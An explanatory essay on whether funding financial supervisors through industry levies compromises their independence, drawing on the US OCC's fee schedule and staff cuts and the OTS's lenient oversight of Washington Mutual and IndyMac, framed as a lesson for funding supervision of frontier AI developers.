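# Funding Supervisors Through Industry Fees: Independence, Capacity and the Regulation of Frontier AI

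## Who pays for a supervisor, and why it might matter

A supervisor is a public body that continuously examines individual firms and can order them to change what they do, unlike an agency that only writes rules. Supervision is most intensive in banking. Bank supervisors review a bank's figures remotely, send inspectors to its offices and step in when it falls below minimum standards of soundness. In extreme cases, as Quintyn and Taylor (2004) point out in *Should Financial Sector Regulators Be Independent?*, they can take a failing bank away from its owners.

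Supervision needs expert staff, and in many countries banks fund their supervisors through a levy, a compulsory payment by regulated firms towards their supervisor's costs. Critics think this makes the supervisor depend on the firms it is meant to discipline. Defenders say it gives the supervisor money that politicians cannot easily withhold. Governments now face the same choice about how to fund the supervision of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and most of the experience they can draw on comes from finance.

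### Where the money comes from

Supervisors usually get their money from one of four sources, or from a mixture. One source is an appropriation, which is money, or permission to spend money, that a legislature grants each year. Japan's financial supervisor got all its money from the central government's budget when Masciandaro, Nieto and Prast (2007) surveyed the field in *Financial Governance of Banking Supervision*.

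Some supervisors charge levies to the firms they oversee, using various formulas. The UK's Financial Services Authority, since abolished, charged annual fees based on a firm's size and the costs of regulation. Slovenia charged banks according to their risk-weighted assets. The US Comptroller of the Currency is the leading example of a supervisor funded by levies. Many supervisors also charge user fees for particular services, such as processing an application, but these seldom cover general supervision.

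A central bank has its own income, mostly seigniorage, the profit from issuing money. If it supervises banks, it can pay its examiners out of that profit before passing the rest to the treasury. Taxpayers still bear the cost, since the treasury receives less, but nobody has to vote on it, and Masciandaro and colleagues describe the expense as more or less hidden in the central bank's accounts. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also gets its money from a central bank. The remaining source is deposit insurance funds, which collect premiums from banks and repay depositors when a bank fails. The agency that runs such a fund can also use it to pay for supervision, as the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation does.

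Knowing where a supervisor's money comes from does not tell us who has budget control (the power to fix or cut its total spending) or whether a firm that pays can take its payment elsewhere, though people often confuse these questions. Sweden and the UK both counted as wholly levy-funded in the 2007 survey, but in Sweden the government proposed the supervisor's budget and parliament decided it, while the UK authority decided its own. In Hong Kong, banks paid licence fees, the government approved the budget, and the monetary authority made up any shortfall.

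Germany shows how hard it is to read influence off a legal arrangement. The firms pay for its supervisor, BaFin, and the finance ministry must approve the budget. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) saw room there for indirect influence by both government and industry. Yet its assessors found no evidence that the ministry had swayed supervisory decisions, according to Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020) in *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?*

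In most countries, a bank can't choose its supervisor unless it moves abroad. The United States is the major exception. A bank's charter there, the licence under which it operates, determines its main supervisor and whom it pays, and the bank can switch charters. Because of this difference, Fraccaroli and colleagues reran their analysis without the American banks, and the results held.

### The argument from dependence

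The worry about levies is part of a broader worry about capture, in which a supervisor drifts towards serving the interests of the firms it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that agencies tend to respond to the best-organised interest groups. Quintyn and Taylor describe how the staff of a captured agency come to equate the industry's interests, or even a single firm's, with the public's. The visible sign of capture is leniency, when ratings, findings or sanctions are milder than the facts about a firm warrant.

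Leniency has other causes too. A government may press a supervisor to keep a failing bank open because closing it would lose it votes. A supervisor may also delay action to protect its own reputation, or because its head hopes for a job at a bank. So the leniency of a supervisor funded by levies is not alone evidence that the levies caused it. That claim requires a mechanism, and there are three plausible ones.

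Fees can influence a supervisor most directly through fear of losing a payer. If a bank can change supervisors, each harsh examination puts the examiner's income at risk. The bank does not need to threaten to leave, because the staff can see the risk themselves. This mechanism disappears if the bank cannot leave.

Payers may also have influence over the budget, even where they are banned from leaving their supervisor. The Dutch central bank, for example, consulted panels of the institutions it supervised before drawing up its supervisory budget and sending it to ministers for approval. There is good reason to consult, since someone should ask whether the money is well spent, but a complaint that supervision costs too much is hard to distinguish from a complaint that there is too much of it. In a companion paper, *Who pays for banking supervision?*, Masciandaro, Nieto and Prast (2007) warn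 that full reliance on fees could turn the banks into potential veto players.

Payer concentration, the share of a supervisor's income that comes from its largest payer or payers, also matters, even if those firms cannot leave and have no say in the budget. A big firm can still pay late, contest the bill in court, merge or fail. The OECD's *Financial resources*, a chapter on a 2021 survey of economic regulators, describes a small example from Albania. To avoid lengthy court procedures, the water regulator met the heads of utilities that had not paid their fees and agreed payment terms with them. A regulator in that position is bargaining with the companies it oversees. *Comparative Study of Regulatory Fiscal Autonomy Around the World* (2013), which covers energy regulators, treats a broad base of income as one mark of a good funding scheme.

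The number of firms paying for a supervisor affects how well it can cope when one leaves. Suppose a supervisor has a budget of 100 and ten firms pay 10 each. If one leaves, the supervisor can cut its spending by a tenth or raise the fee for each remaining firm to about 11.1. Either option is unpleasant but manageable. If instead two firms pay 50 each and one leaves, the supervisor must either halve its spending or double the remaining firm's fee to 100, which would give that firm a strong reason to leave too, if it can.

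This overstates the damage somewhat, because a supervisor with fewer firms has less to do. Suppose half of its budget of 100 pays for things it needs regardless of the number of firms, such as technical specialists and computer systems, and the other half pays for examining the firms. With ten payers, one departure cuts costs to 95, and each remaining firm's bill rises from 10 to about 10.6. With two payers, one departure cuts costs to 75, and the last firm's bill rises from 50 to 75. The more of its budget a supervisor spends on shared expertise, the more the last firm's bill rises.

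The same arithmetic applies to lobbying. If the supervisor's budget is cut by 10, each of ten equal payers saves 1, which is hardly worth lobbying for, but each of two equal payers saves 5.

### The argument from capacity

Defenders of levies start from the danger of political interference. Quintyn and Taylor, writing for the IMF after the financial crises of the 1990s, thought politicians had done more harm to supervision than banks had. In Indonesia, supervisors were reluctant to act against banks with links to the Suharto family. In Korea, the finance ministry's weak supervision of firms outside the central bank's reach encouraged excessive risk-taking, which helped bring on the crisis of 1997. A yearly appropriation gives politicians another way to influence supervisors, which a levy can remove. The OECD calls the budget decision a "pinch-point" for undue influence.

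A levy protects a supervisor from politicians only if they also lack control over its budget, and they usually have it. The OECD surveyed 57 regulators of industries such as energy, water and transport, half of which were funded entirely by fees. Yet 91% of those that answered the question submitted their costs to a legislature or other budget authority for approval before each budget cycle, and 90% had annual budgets. The political interference in Quintyn and Taylor's cases also came mostly through ministries and personal connections, and a levy would have done little about either.

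A levy set as a fixed percentage of firms' assets or revenue can also grow with the industry, without a new vote. But four in five of the OECD's fee-funded regulators set their fees to recover their costs, so their income follows the approved budget, however fast the industry grows. A percentage levy also shrinks in a slump. Quintyn and Taylor observe that firms have most trouble paying during a crisis, when the supervisor has most to do, and recommend that supervisors build up reserves in advance.

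Staff pay is perhaps the most practical reason the source of funding matters. A supervisor competes for experts with the firms it oversees, and those firms can usually offer more. Levy income can fund higher salaries without taxpayers' money, but this helps little if the supervisor is legally bound to civil service pay scales.

The remaining argument is that it is fair for firms to pay for supervision of the risks they create, and a levy can charge riskier firms more. Masciandaro and colleagues accept the point about risk but doubt that the wider question of who should pay matters much in practice in banking. Banks pass the cost on to their customers, and nearly every household has a bank account, so depositors and taxpayers are largely the same people. The fairness argument would matter more in an industry with a narrower set of customers.

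Masciandaro and colleagues suggest that a supervisor might find it easier to stay independent if it is funded by both levies and public money. But in an OECD survey from early 2021, 41% of regulators with mixed funding reported that they had lacked sufficient money over the previous five years, a considerably higher share than among those with a single source. The OECD cautions that this is only a correlation, and the pandemic had upset many budgets by the time of the survey.

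### What the standards require and what countries do

International standards do not prescribe either source of funding. The Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) are the de facto minimum standards for bank supervisors, and the IMF and World Bank use them to assess countries. Under Principle 2, as set out in the Committee's *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024), neither government nor industry may interfere in a way that compromises the supervisor's operational independence, and the method of financing must not undermine its autonomy. The supervisor must also be able to pay for enough staff with skills to match the banks' risks, at salaries that attract and keep them, and for outside experts, training, technology and travel. Either a levy or an appropriation could meet or fail this standard.

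In their IMF pamphlet, Quintyn and Taylor recommend that a supervisor funded from the government's budget propose the sum itself and justify it by objective criteria. If industry fees fund the supervisor, they recommend that it set the fees jointly with the government. Joint fee-setting guards against the supervisor becoming dependent on the firms that pay it, but it also gives back to the government some of the influence that a levy was supposed to remove. In *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), the OECD similarly urges attention to how regulators' funding needs are determined and how the money is appropriated and spent, whatever its source.

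*Regulatory independence and financial stability* (Sowerbutts, 2025) cites an IMF finding that 80% of countries fall short of the core principle on supervisory independence, a worse record than for any other core principle.

How common levies are depends on where a country puts its supervisor. Masciandaro and colleagues classified the main bank supervisor in 90 countries by who paid for it:

| Main bank supervisor | Public money only | Mixed | Levies only |
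|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank (53 countries) | 48 | 3 | 2 |
| Separate authority (37 countries) | 8 | 6 | 23 |
| All 90 countries | 56 | 9 | 25 |

Levies were thus normal for separate authorities and rare for central banks. These figures are nearly twenty years old and rough. "Public money" covers both appropriations and seigniorage, deposit insurance funds have no category of their own, and the United States counts as publicly funded because the survey treated the Federal Reserve as the country's main supervisor. The survey did report a trend towards levies, since countries with new or newly reorganised supervisors had generally introduced them.

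After allowing for other differences between countries, the researchers found that public funding was much more likely where the central bank was the supervisor, and less likely in Europe. The data also weakly suggested that payer concentration, in the form of a few dominant banks, was associated with less use of public funding. They had expected the opposite, because public money could protect against capture. Overall, it seemed to them that countries had not chosen their funding regimes deliberately, either to reduce the risk of capture or to make the beneficiaries pay. If that is right, the popularity of levies is poor evidence that they work.

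The research on independence does not fill the gap either. Sowerbutts reports that across 98 countries between 1999 and 2019, each one-unit rise in an index of supervisory independence was associated with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in banks' bad loans. That supports the defenders' claim that insulation from politicians is worth having. But the budgetary part of the index measures the role of elected officials in approving the budget. Fraccaroli and colleagues, who built the earlier version, deliberately left out the source of the money, so a supervisor could score well on such an index while getting half its income from one bank. They also note that banks could still influence an independent supervisor directly, through bribes or job offers.

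## The US Comptroller of the Currency

Most of the regulators that the OECD surveyed needed a legislature or other budget authority to approve their costs, even where industry paid. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main supervisor of national banks in the United States, sets its own budget and levy without a vote in Congress. If a levy can protect a supervisor from politicians, the protection should be easiest to see at the OCC.

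The OCC is a Treasury bureau that Congress created in 1863. It charters and supervises national banks. It also supervises federal savings associations, which concentrate on home loans, and federally licensed branches of foreign banks. At the end of September 2025 it oversaw about 1,000 institutions, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*. These institutions hold nearly two-thirds of US commercial banking assets, according to the OCC's annual report, which is included in Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's Financial Statements* (2026).

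### How the OCC raises its money

The OCC's financial independence comes from a few provisions in title 12 of the US Code, which covers banking. Section 482 lets the Comptroller, who heads the agency, impose whatever assessments and fees are necessary or appropriate to meet the agency's expenses. Section 16 gives the Comptroller sole authority over how the agency spends the money, and under section 481 the money does not count as appropriated funds. The OCC still sends Congress a budget document each year but requests no funding in it. The main legal limit is that charges must match costs. In its *Supporting Statement* on the fee rules, the OCC reads the statutes as requiring it to set charges that meet the expenses of its authorised activities.

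The formula is in part 8 of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). The regulation sets brackets by asset size but has letters in place of the dollar amounts. The OCC publishes the amounts in a notice each year, around the start of December. It can therefore change its rates without amending the regulation, and did so partway through 2025.

Banks pay the OCC twice a year. The OCC calculates each bill from the bank's balance sheet at the end of December or June, gives at least seven business days' notice, and withdraws the money from the bank's account on 31 March or 30 September. This gives banks much less room to haggle than the Albanian water regulator's late payers had. But a bank that has left OCC supervision by the end of December owes nothing for the following half-year, so the OCC loses the income within months of a bank switching charters.

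Total assets are a poor measure of the work some banks create for the OCC. A few specialised credit card banks sell many of their loans to investors, which takes the loans off the balance sheet while the bank still runs the accounts. The OCC charges these banks an additional fee based on the balances customers owe. It also charges specialised trust banks based on the assets they manage for others. From September 2027 it will collect assessments under new provisions for issuers of stablecoins, which are digital tokens with a value tied to a currency. It will discount the charge on these issuers' reserve assets by 35%.

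### What a bank pays

The rate falls as a bank grows. *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2025) contains the OCC's schedule in force until the end of 2026. Each half-year, a bank pays about 8.2 cents per $1,000 on assets between $2 million and $20 million. The marginal rate drops in steps to about 2.7 cents per $1,000 on assets above $250 billion. A plausible reason is that a bank ten times as large probably doesn't need ten times as many examiners.

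A mid-sized bank with $30 billion in assets and a good rating pays $645,293 on its first $20 billion and $281,820 on the remaining $10 billion, or $927,113 for the half-year. If its assets stay the same, it pays about $1.85 million over the year.

The same arithmetic for other sizes shows how the burden is spread:

| Bank's assets | Yearly bill at 2026 rates | Per $100,000 of assets |
|---|---|---|
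| $500 million | $51,000 | $10.19 |
| $30 billion | $1.85 million | $6.18 |
| $1 trillion | $55.2 million | $5.52 |

The small bank pays nearly twice the rate of the giant one, but the OCC depends far more on the giant bank's fees. A bank with $3 trillion in assets, roughly the scale of the largest American banks, would owe about $165 million a year, or 15% of the assessments the OCC expected to collect in the fiscal year to September 2026. The OCC's fee income is therefore considerably concentrated, even with about 1,000 payers.

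### The surcharge for poorly rated banks

Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bank with an overall rating of 3 pays a 50% surcharge, and a bank rated 4 or 5 pays a 100% surcharge. The $30 billion bank's yearly bill would rise from $1.85 million to $2.78 million with a rating of 3 and to $3.71 million with a rating of 4.

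The OCC would collect an extra $1.85 million a year by downgrading this bank from 2 to 4, so on its face the formula gives the agency a financial reason to be strict. Critics of fee funding usually expect the opposite, that a supervisor that lives on levies will go easy on the firms that pay them.

I doubt the reward is strong, however.

The OCC levies the surcharge to cover the cost of the extra examination a troubled bank needs, so the agency may end up no better off. The money does not go to the examiners who assign the rating. A bank facing a downgrade also has more reason to dispute it or to look for another charter, and the OCC would lose the whole fee if the bank left.

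The surcharge also adds proportionally less to the largest banks' fees, because it applies only to the fee on the first $250 billion of assets. A rating of 4 would increase the trillion-dollar bank's bill by about $14 million, or about a quarter. Before 2025 the cap was $40 billion. The OCC raised it in *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2024), which increased the largest possible surcharge from about $1.7 million to $9.2 million per half-year at that year's rates.

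The share of banks rated 3 or worse rose from 4% in fiscal 2021 to 7% in fiscal 2025. Examiners may have become tougher or banks weaker, so the ratings alone do not show whether the incentive works.

Unlike its fees, the fines the OCC collects must go to the Treasury. It imposed about $450 million in penalties in fiscal 2025, equal to more than a third of its spending. Without that rule, a supervisor short of money could balance its budget by fining banks.

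### Budget, staff and pay

Treasury OIG reports that the OCC had revenue of $1,307 million in fiscal 2025. Assessments supplied 94% of it, and most of the rest was interest on Treasury securities. The agency also had reserves of about $1.6 billion, more than a year's spending. The OCC has followed Quintyn and Taylor's advice that supervisors build up reserves before a crisis.

The agency committed $1,302 million that year, about three-quarters of it for staff pay and benefits. It expected to commit $1,204 million in fiscal 2026 and, provisionally, $1,149 million in fiscal 2027. The annual report for fiscal 2025 lists 3,138 employees, two-thirds of them examiners. The OCC expected its full-time equivalents, which count staff time over the whole year, to fall from 3,482 in fiscal 2025 to 2,767 in fiscal 2026.

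The OCC can pay these people more than most federal agencies could. After hundreds of savings institutions collapsed in the 1980s, Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989, which let the Comptroller set pay outside the General Schedule, the standard civil service pay scale. The Act also required the federal bank regulators to seek pay and benefits comparable with one another's, which limits how far they can outbid each other for staff.

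The difference in pay is large. OCC staff earned an average of about $182,000 before benefits in fiscal 2025, based on the agency's pay bill divided by its full-time equivalents. The General Schedule capped pay at $195,200 in 2025, even for its most senior staff.

It is harder to show how much this has helped hiring. The OCC had between about 3,480 and 3,620 full-time equivalent staff from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2024, so it was evidently able to replace people who left. But staff totals also depend on how many posts an agency chooses to fund, and they do not measure the quality of the applicants it turned away or never attracted.

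An agency does not need a levy to have freedom over pay, either. In 2002 Congress gave similar freedom to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which both rely on annual appropriations.

### Why the staff shrank

For 2025 the OCC raised its marginal rates by 16% on assets above $40 billion and by 2.65%, for inflation, on assets below that. In September 2025 it cut rates by 30% on assets up to $40 billion and by 22% on assets above that. It held rates steady for 2026. On 1 December 2026 it announced a further 25% cut for 2027 in its *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure*.

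For the bank with $30 billion in assets, a full year at each set of rates would cost:

| Rates in force | Rated 1 or 2 | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| From January 2025 | $2.65 million | $5.30 million |
| From September 2025 to December 2026 | $1.85 million | $3.71 million |
| From January 2027 | $1.39 million | $2.78 million |

A bank in serious trouble will therefore pay only slightly more in 2027 than a healthy bank of the same size paid at the start of 2025.

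Staff numbers fell over the same period, but the order of events suggests that a shortage of money was not the cause. The OCC dismissed 76 probationary employees in February 2025, many of whom worked in the supervision of midsize and community banks. Bloomberg Tax's *OCC Sheds 140 Employees in Trump Buyout as Terminations Loom* reports that another 140 people then took the Trump administration's government-wide offer of deferred resignation. The first fee cut came about six months later.

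The best evidence is a plan that the OCC drew up under an acting Comptroller, before that fee cut. The OCC's *Congressional Budget Justification* for fiscal 2026 projected a 30% fall in full-time equivalents, from 3,688 to 2,571, through the agency's own buyouts and two rounds of the Treasury's resignation programme. It projected no fall in assessments. Spending would drop by 22%, and the agency's unspent balances would grow to more than $2 billion.

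The OCC's net position improved by nearly $17 million in fiscal 2025, even though its programme costs exceeded its revenue by about $67 million. Those costs included $78 million that other parts of the government bore on its behalf.

Other supervisors that do not rely on appropriations lost staff at the same time. The National Credit Union Administration expected to lose 31% of its central office staff and about 20% of its regional staff through voluntary departures, according to regreport.info's *Some 250 employees expected to leave NCUA this year* (2025). American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns* reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's division for handling failed banks lost 22% of its workforce in 2025. These agencies have different payers and sources of income, but they all operated under a president who wanted a smaller federal workforce.

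The OCC's own leaders wanted lighter supervision as well. Jonathan Gould, who became Comptroller in July 2025, told senators that since the 2008 financial crisis Washington had too often tried to eliminate risks instead of managing them (OCC, *Comptroller Gould Testifies on Agency Priorities*, 2026). In June 2026 the agency offered another round of buyouts after reviewing its operations (Bloomberg Law, *OCC Preparing for New Round of Job Cuts as Top Officials Depart*, 2026). In August it directed examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far they could look back (Sanneh, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, 2026). A month later Gould limited the number of days examiners could spend at a bank (Sanneh, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*, 2026).

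So the leadership chose the reduction, and the fee cuts followed from it. Whether the OCC can still do its job is a separate question. Gould argues that examiners had been spending time on matters with little bearing on a bank's soundness. If so, a smaller staff could do the important work just as well. Newsroom America's *OCC Cuts Assessment Rates by 25 Percent for 2027* (2026) quotes the OCC as saying that the 2027 rates leave it ample resources, including for training and technology.

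But the departures were uneven. *How staff exodus could leave the OCC high and dry*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, cites sources who said that some teams were losing well over two-thirds of their people, which raised concern that the OCC might be unable to carry out some of its responsibilities. Buyouts are a poor way to choose which skills to keep, because the people with the best offers elsewhere have the most reason to accept.

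The OCC's reported enforcement actions also fell, from 156 in fiscal 2024, according to regreport.info's *OCC annual report notes sound banking system* (2024), to 90 in fiscal 2025. These totals mix minor and major actions and cover months under both administrations, so they are weak evidence of leniency. Weak supervision may also take years to show up in bank failures.

The cut in assessment rates for 2027 could turn a choice about staffing into a lasting limit on the OCC's income. Before deciding the new rates, the OCC estimated that assessments would bring in $1,089 million a year. A 25% cut would reduce that to about $816 million, and total income to about $895 million, against provisional spending of $1,149 million. The gap of roughly $250 million a year would use up the agency's unspent balances in about seven years. Yet the OCC says the cut will slow the growth of its surplus, which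 implies that it still expects income to exceed spending. Either bank assets have grown a great deal or the OCC now intends to spend far less than it told Congress.

### Protection from Congress but not from the President

The levy did protect the OCC from Congress. Legislators cannot shrink the agency by refusing it an appropriation, and a government shutdown does not interrupt its income. They would have to change the law to cut its budget against the Comptroller's wishes.

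The President can influence the OCC more easily. The President appoints the Comptroller to a five-year term with the Senate's consent, and under 12 U.S.C. 2 can remove the Comptroller early by giving the Senate reasons. The Comptroller's sole authority over spending therefore offers little protection against a president who has chosen a Comptroller with the same aims. Even before Gould's appointment had fully affected the budget, the OCC followed Treasury guidance on costs in fiscal 2025 by limiting travel and cancelling discretionary contracts, although the money came from banks.

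The OCC's freedom from appropriations may even have made the staff cuts easier. A legislature that controls an agency's budget can use it to protect the agency, for example by requiring a minimum number of examiners, but Congress had no annual spending bill for the OCC in which to do this. The savings also went to the banks as lower fees. At 2027 rates, a bank with $1 trillion in assets will pay about $30 million a year less than at the rates of early 2025. This gives banks a reason to oppose any Comptroller who wants to reverse the cuts, though it does not show that banks brought them about.

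Unlike the head of an agency funded by congressional appropriations, a future Comptroller could still pay for new examiners without a vote in Congress, by drawing on the reserves, if they last, and raising the rates again by notice. Training those examiners would take longer than finding the money.

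## The US Office of Thrift Supervision

Until 2011 the OCC had a rival within the Treasury, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which chartered and supervised thrifts. These are savings institutions that must hold most of their assets in mortgage lending. Congress created the OTS in 1989 in response to the savings and loan crisis, as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) recounts. Like the OCC, it drew its funding from assessments rather than appropriations. It billed thrifts twice a year according to their size, condition and complexity, and in 2008 they paid it $267.3 million.

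The OTS competed openly for fee-paying institutions. Its director, John Reich, wrote in the Office of Thrift Supervision's *Annual Report 2007* (2007) that one of his major goals was to highlight the strengths of the thrift charter. Officials took an information booth to banking conferences and talked to executives about the charter's value. The report printed a letter from a thrift executive who thought the charter was the best in banking and urged the agency to promote it.

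### How a bank switched charters

In 2007 a bank could hold a national charter from the OCC, a thrift charter from the OTS or a charter from a state. A bank needed a charter that allowed its business, so the thrift charter appealed mainly to mortgage lenders. To switch, a bank applied to the new supervisor and notified the old one. If the new supervisor approved, it took over examining the bank and collecting its assessments. The bank kept its branches, customers and deposit insurance.

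The agency that decided on the application was therefore the one that stood to gain the income. The old supervisor lost it within months.

Countrywide Financial, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, with about $200 billion in assets at its height, took this route in 2007. The OCC supervised its bank, and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company. After "several months of strategic analysis", Countrywide notified both regulators and the OTS that it wanted a thrift charter, according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion*. The OTS approved the change and took over supervision of both the bank and its parent on 12 March that year.

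Countrywide said that having a single main supervisor would better position it to grow. Its chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, said the change aligned supervision with the company's strategy, according to National Mortgage News's report on the approval. The trade press was blunter, and Inside Mortgage Finance's *Countrywide Tells OCC It Wants to Become a Thrift* carried a headline about a friendlier OTS and less oversight. HousingWire, citing a Financial Week story, pointed to easier supervision and lighter capital requirements.

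Fees were probably a minor consideration for Countrywide, although it is unclear what the company paid each supervisor. The OTS's largest thrift paid it roughly $10 a year for every $100,000 of assets. At that rate, each $100 billion of assets that Countrywide brought would have been worth about $10 million a year to the OTS, or nearly 4% of its assessments. That was a trivial cost for a company that made more than $400 billion of home loans a year. Supervisors in this position have little to gain by competing on price, because banks care much more about how strictly they are supervised.

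### Washington Mutual's share of the budget

The largest thrift was Washington Mutual (WaMu), based in Seattle, with more than $300 billion in assets. It supplied 12% to 15% of the OTS's assessment revenue from 2003 to 2008, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010). If WaMu had switched charters, the OTS would have had to raise every other thrift's fees by 14% to 18% to maintain its budget.

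The OTS would have saved little if it no longer had to examine WaMu. Its staff spent about 31,000 hours on each of the last two examinations. At the Senate subcommittee's hearing, published as *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), Senator Tom Coburn compared this to the work of 15 full-time employees. The Treasury's inspector general, Eric Thorson, testified there that WaMu paid the OTS more than $30 million a year. That is about $1,000 per examination hour, so much of the money presumably went to headquarters, specialists and the supervision of smaller thrifts.

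### What the examiners found

The OTS did not neglect WaMu. Its examiners recorded 545 problems with the thrift's soundness in six examinations, and the agency nearly doubled the hours it spent there:

| Examination | OTS staff hours | Findings | Findings classed as "criticisms" | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 17,825 | 148 | 25 | 2 |
| 2004 | 22,838 | 116 | 11 | 2 |
| 2005 | 29,545 | 64 | 11 | 2 |
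| 2006 | 30,784 | 45 | 3 | 2 |
| 2007 | 31,521 | 68 | 1 | 2 |
| 2008 | 31,273 | 104 | 16 | 3, then 4 |

Many of the findings concerned careless lending. In 2007, for example, examiners noted that WaMu had 14 employees to oversee more than 34,000 outside mortgage brokers. They also objected to "stated income" loans, for which WaMu took the borrower's word about income. By the end of that year, these made up half of its subprime loans (those to borrowers with weak credit), 73% of its option ARMs and 90% of its home equity loans. Option ARMs were adjustable-rate mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the interest due, with the unpaid interest added to their debt.

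The number of criticisms, the most serious class of finding, fell from 25 to 1 before the crisis. Part of the fall may reflect real progress, since examiners thought WaMu's lending to borrowers with good credit had improved. But WaMu also lobbied over how findings were classified. In May 2006 its staff persuaded the OTS to reissue a memo on lending standards with a criticism downgraded to a "recommendation", as the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in WaMu's emails.

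Throughout this period the OTS gave WaMu an overall rating of 2, which means "fundamentally sound". Examiners told the inspectors general that it would have been hard to lower their rating of WaMu's loans while the bank was making money and borrowers were repaying. The OTS's own handbook warned that profits do not excuse a high exposure to credit risk.

### How senior officials responded

At the hearing, senators and both inspectors general agreed that examiners had found the problems but their superiors had failed to act on them. In May 2007 an OTS policy official in Washington told WaMu's chief examiner that agency policy treated loans with no information on income or assets as unsafe. Darrel Dochow, who ran the OTS's western region, replied that staff should be careful about presenting this official's views as OTS policy.

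In October 2006 the federal bank supervisors jointly issued guidance for the whole industry, advising lenders to check that borrowers could afford their full payments once any introductory rate ended. The OTS had used WaMu's data to argue for looser standards. After the guidance came out, the OTS told WaMu that it considered the wording flexible, and it gave thrifts extra time to comply. WaMu had calculated that compliance could cut its option ARM lending by a third, and its chief risk officer advised waiting until the company had to act.

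The OTS lowered WaMu's rating to 3 in February 2008, after large losses, and asked the board for a resolution to fix the problems. A WaMu officer drafted it. Two of Dochow's managers objected that the draft required no specific corrections, but he accepted it. In July, Reich decided that WaMu must also sign a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement to correct its weaknesses. He apologized in an email to the chief executive, Kerry Killinger, and conceded that outsiders would probably be surprised the OTS didn't have one already. WaMu then persuaded the agency to drop an outside review of the board's oversight. The OTS signed the memorandum on 7 September, 18 days before WaMu failed.

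### The dispute over WaMu's rating

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured WaMu's deposits, so it had a large stake in the quality of the OTS's work. It estimated that liquidating WaMu would have cost $41.5 billion, enough to nearly empty its insurance fund. But under a 2002 agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show that a thrift posed a heightened risk before it could send in its own examiners. The inspectors general called this logic circular, because the FDIC needed access to assess that risk.

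In 2006 the OTS refused the FDIC's request to join an examination of WaMu, and two months later it relented only in part. In 2007 it let FDIC staff in but would not show them the home loan files. In May 2008 the FDIC began to argue that WaMu deserved a rating of 4 because it needed another $5 billion in capital. The OTS considered a recent $2 billion contribution from WaMu's parent company sufficient and thought the FDIC's model used faulty assumptions.

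On 18 September the OTS agreed to lower WaMu's rating to 4. Depositors were already withdrawing their money, and a week later the OTS closed the bank. The FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase for $1.89 billion, at no cost to the deposit insurance fund.

### IndyMac

The OTS was also lenient with IndyMac, a Californian thrift with about a tenth of WaMu's assets. In May 2008 IndyMac received $50 million from its parent company. Without this money, IndyMac's accounts for the quarter to March would have shown risk-based capital below the 10% it needed to count as well capitalised. According to *Audit finds OTS helped banks cook their books* (2009), IndyMac's chief executive asked Dochow whether the thrift could record $18 million of the money as if it had arrived in March, and Dochow agreed.

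IndyMac failed in July, costing the FDIC $10.7 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulator provided cover for IndyMac*, Reich called the backdating a relatively small factor in the failure, and he was probably right, given the size of the losses. But IndyMac's was not the only case. Treasury OIG's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) examined backdating at six thrifts, and ProPublica's *IndyMac Exposes Rift Between Regulators* reported that the cases were not confined to Dochow's region.

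### Did the fees make the OTS lenient?

The case that fees influenced the OTS is plausible but circumstantial. The agency depended heavily on one payer, which could leave, and it was trying to attract others. In a May 2007 email, Reich called Killinger "my largest constituent". Reich told senators that the word was a habit from working on Capitol Hill. The phrase suggests deference but doesn't mention money.

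Several people raised the fees when Senate investigators asked why the OTS had been so lenient. WaMu's former chief risk officer, James Vanasek, wondered whether the OTS would have survived if WaMu had failed. Thorson listed fees among the possible reasons for supervisors' hesitation but added, "I do not know." The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded only that it was "possible" that WaMu's importance to the budget had tempered the agency's oversight. It cited WaMu's share of the fees and the risk that WaMu would switch charters, but no document in which an OTS official weighed either.

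The fee formula also complicates the argument, because a downgrade should have raised WaMu's bill, as it would have at the OCC. Leniency was also a poor way to protect fee income in the long run, since the OTS lost the entire fee when WaMu failed. Fear of losing WaMu makes sense as a motive only if officials thought it was more likely to leave than to collapse, and they may well have, given how highly they rated it.

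A deregulatory outlook explains more of the agency's conduct. Ronald Cathcart, Vanasek's successor, had worked at banks under the OCC and the Canadian supervisor, and thought the OTS believed in self-regulation. The OTS even relied on WaMu's own system to track whether WaMu had fixed the problems examiners found, an arrangement it had with no other thrift. A deregulatory outlook would also explain why IndyMac, which must have mattered much less to the agency's budget, still received high ratings until shortly before it failed. Levies alone cannot explain the difference Cathcart saw, because the OCC relied on them too. However, the two explanations overlap, because an agency that advertises its charter to executives may come to favour light supervision partly for the sake of its income.

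The thrift industry had also been shrinking for years, which gave the OTS reason to worry about its own future. An agency funded by Congress would have had reason to worry too, since legislators might not pay for a supervisor with few firms left to supervise. But a levy makes the threat more immediate, because the agency loses fee income each time a firm leaves.

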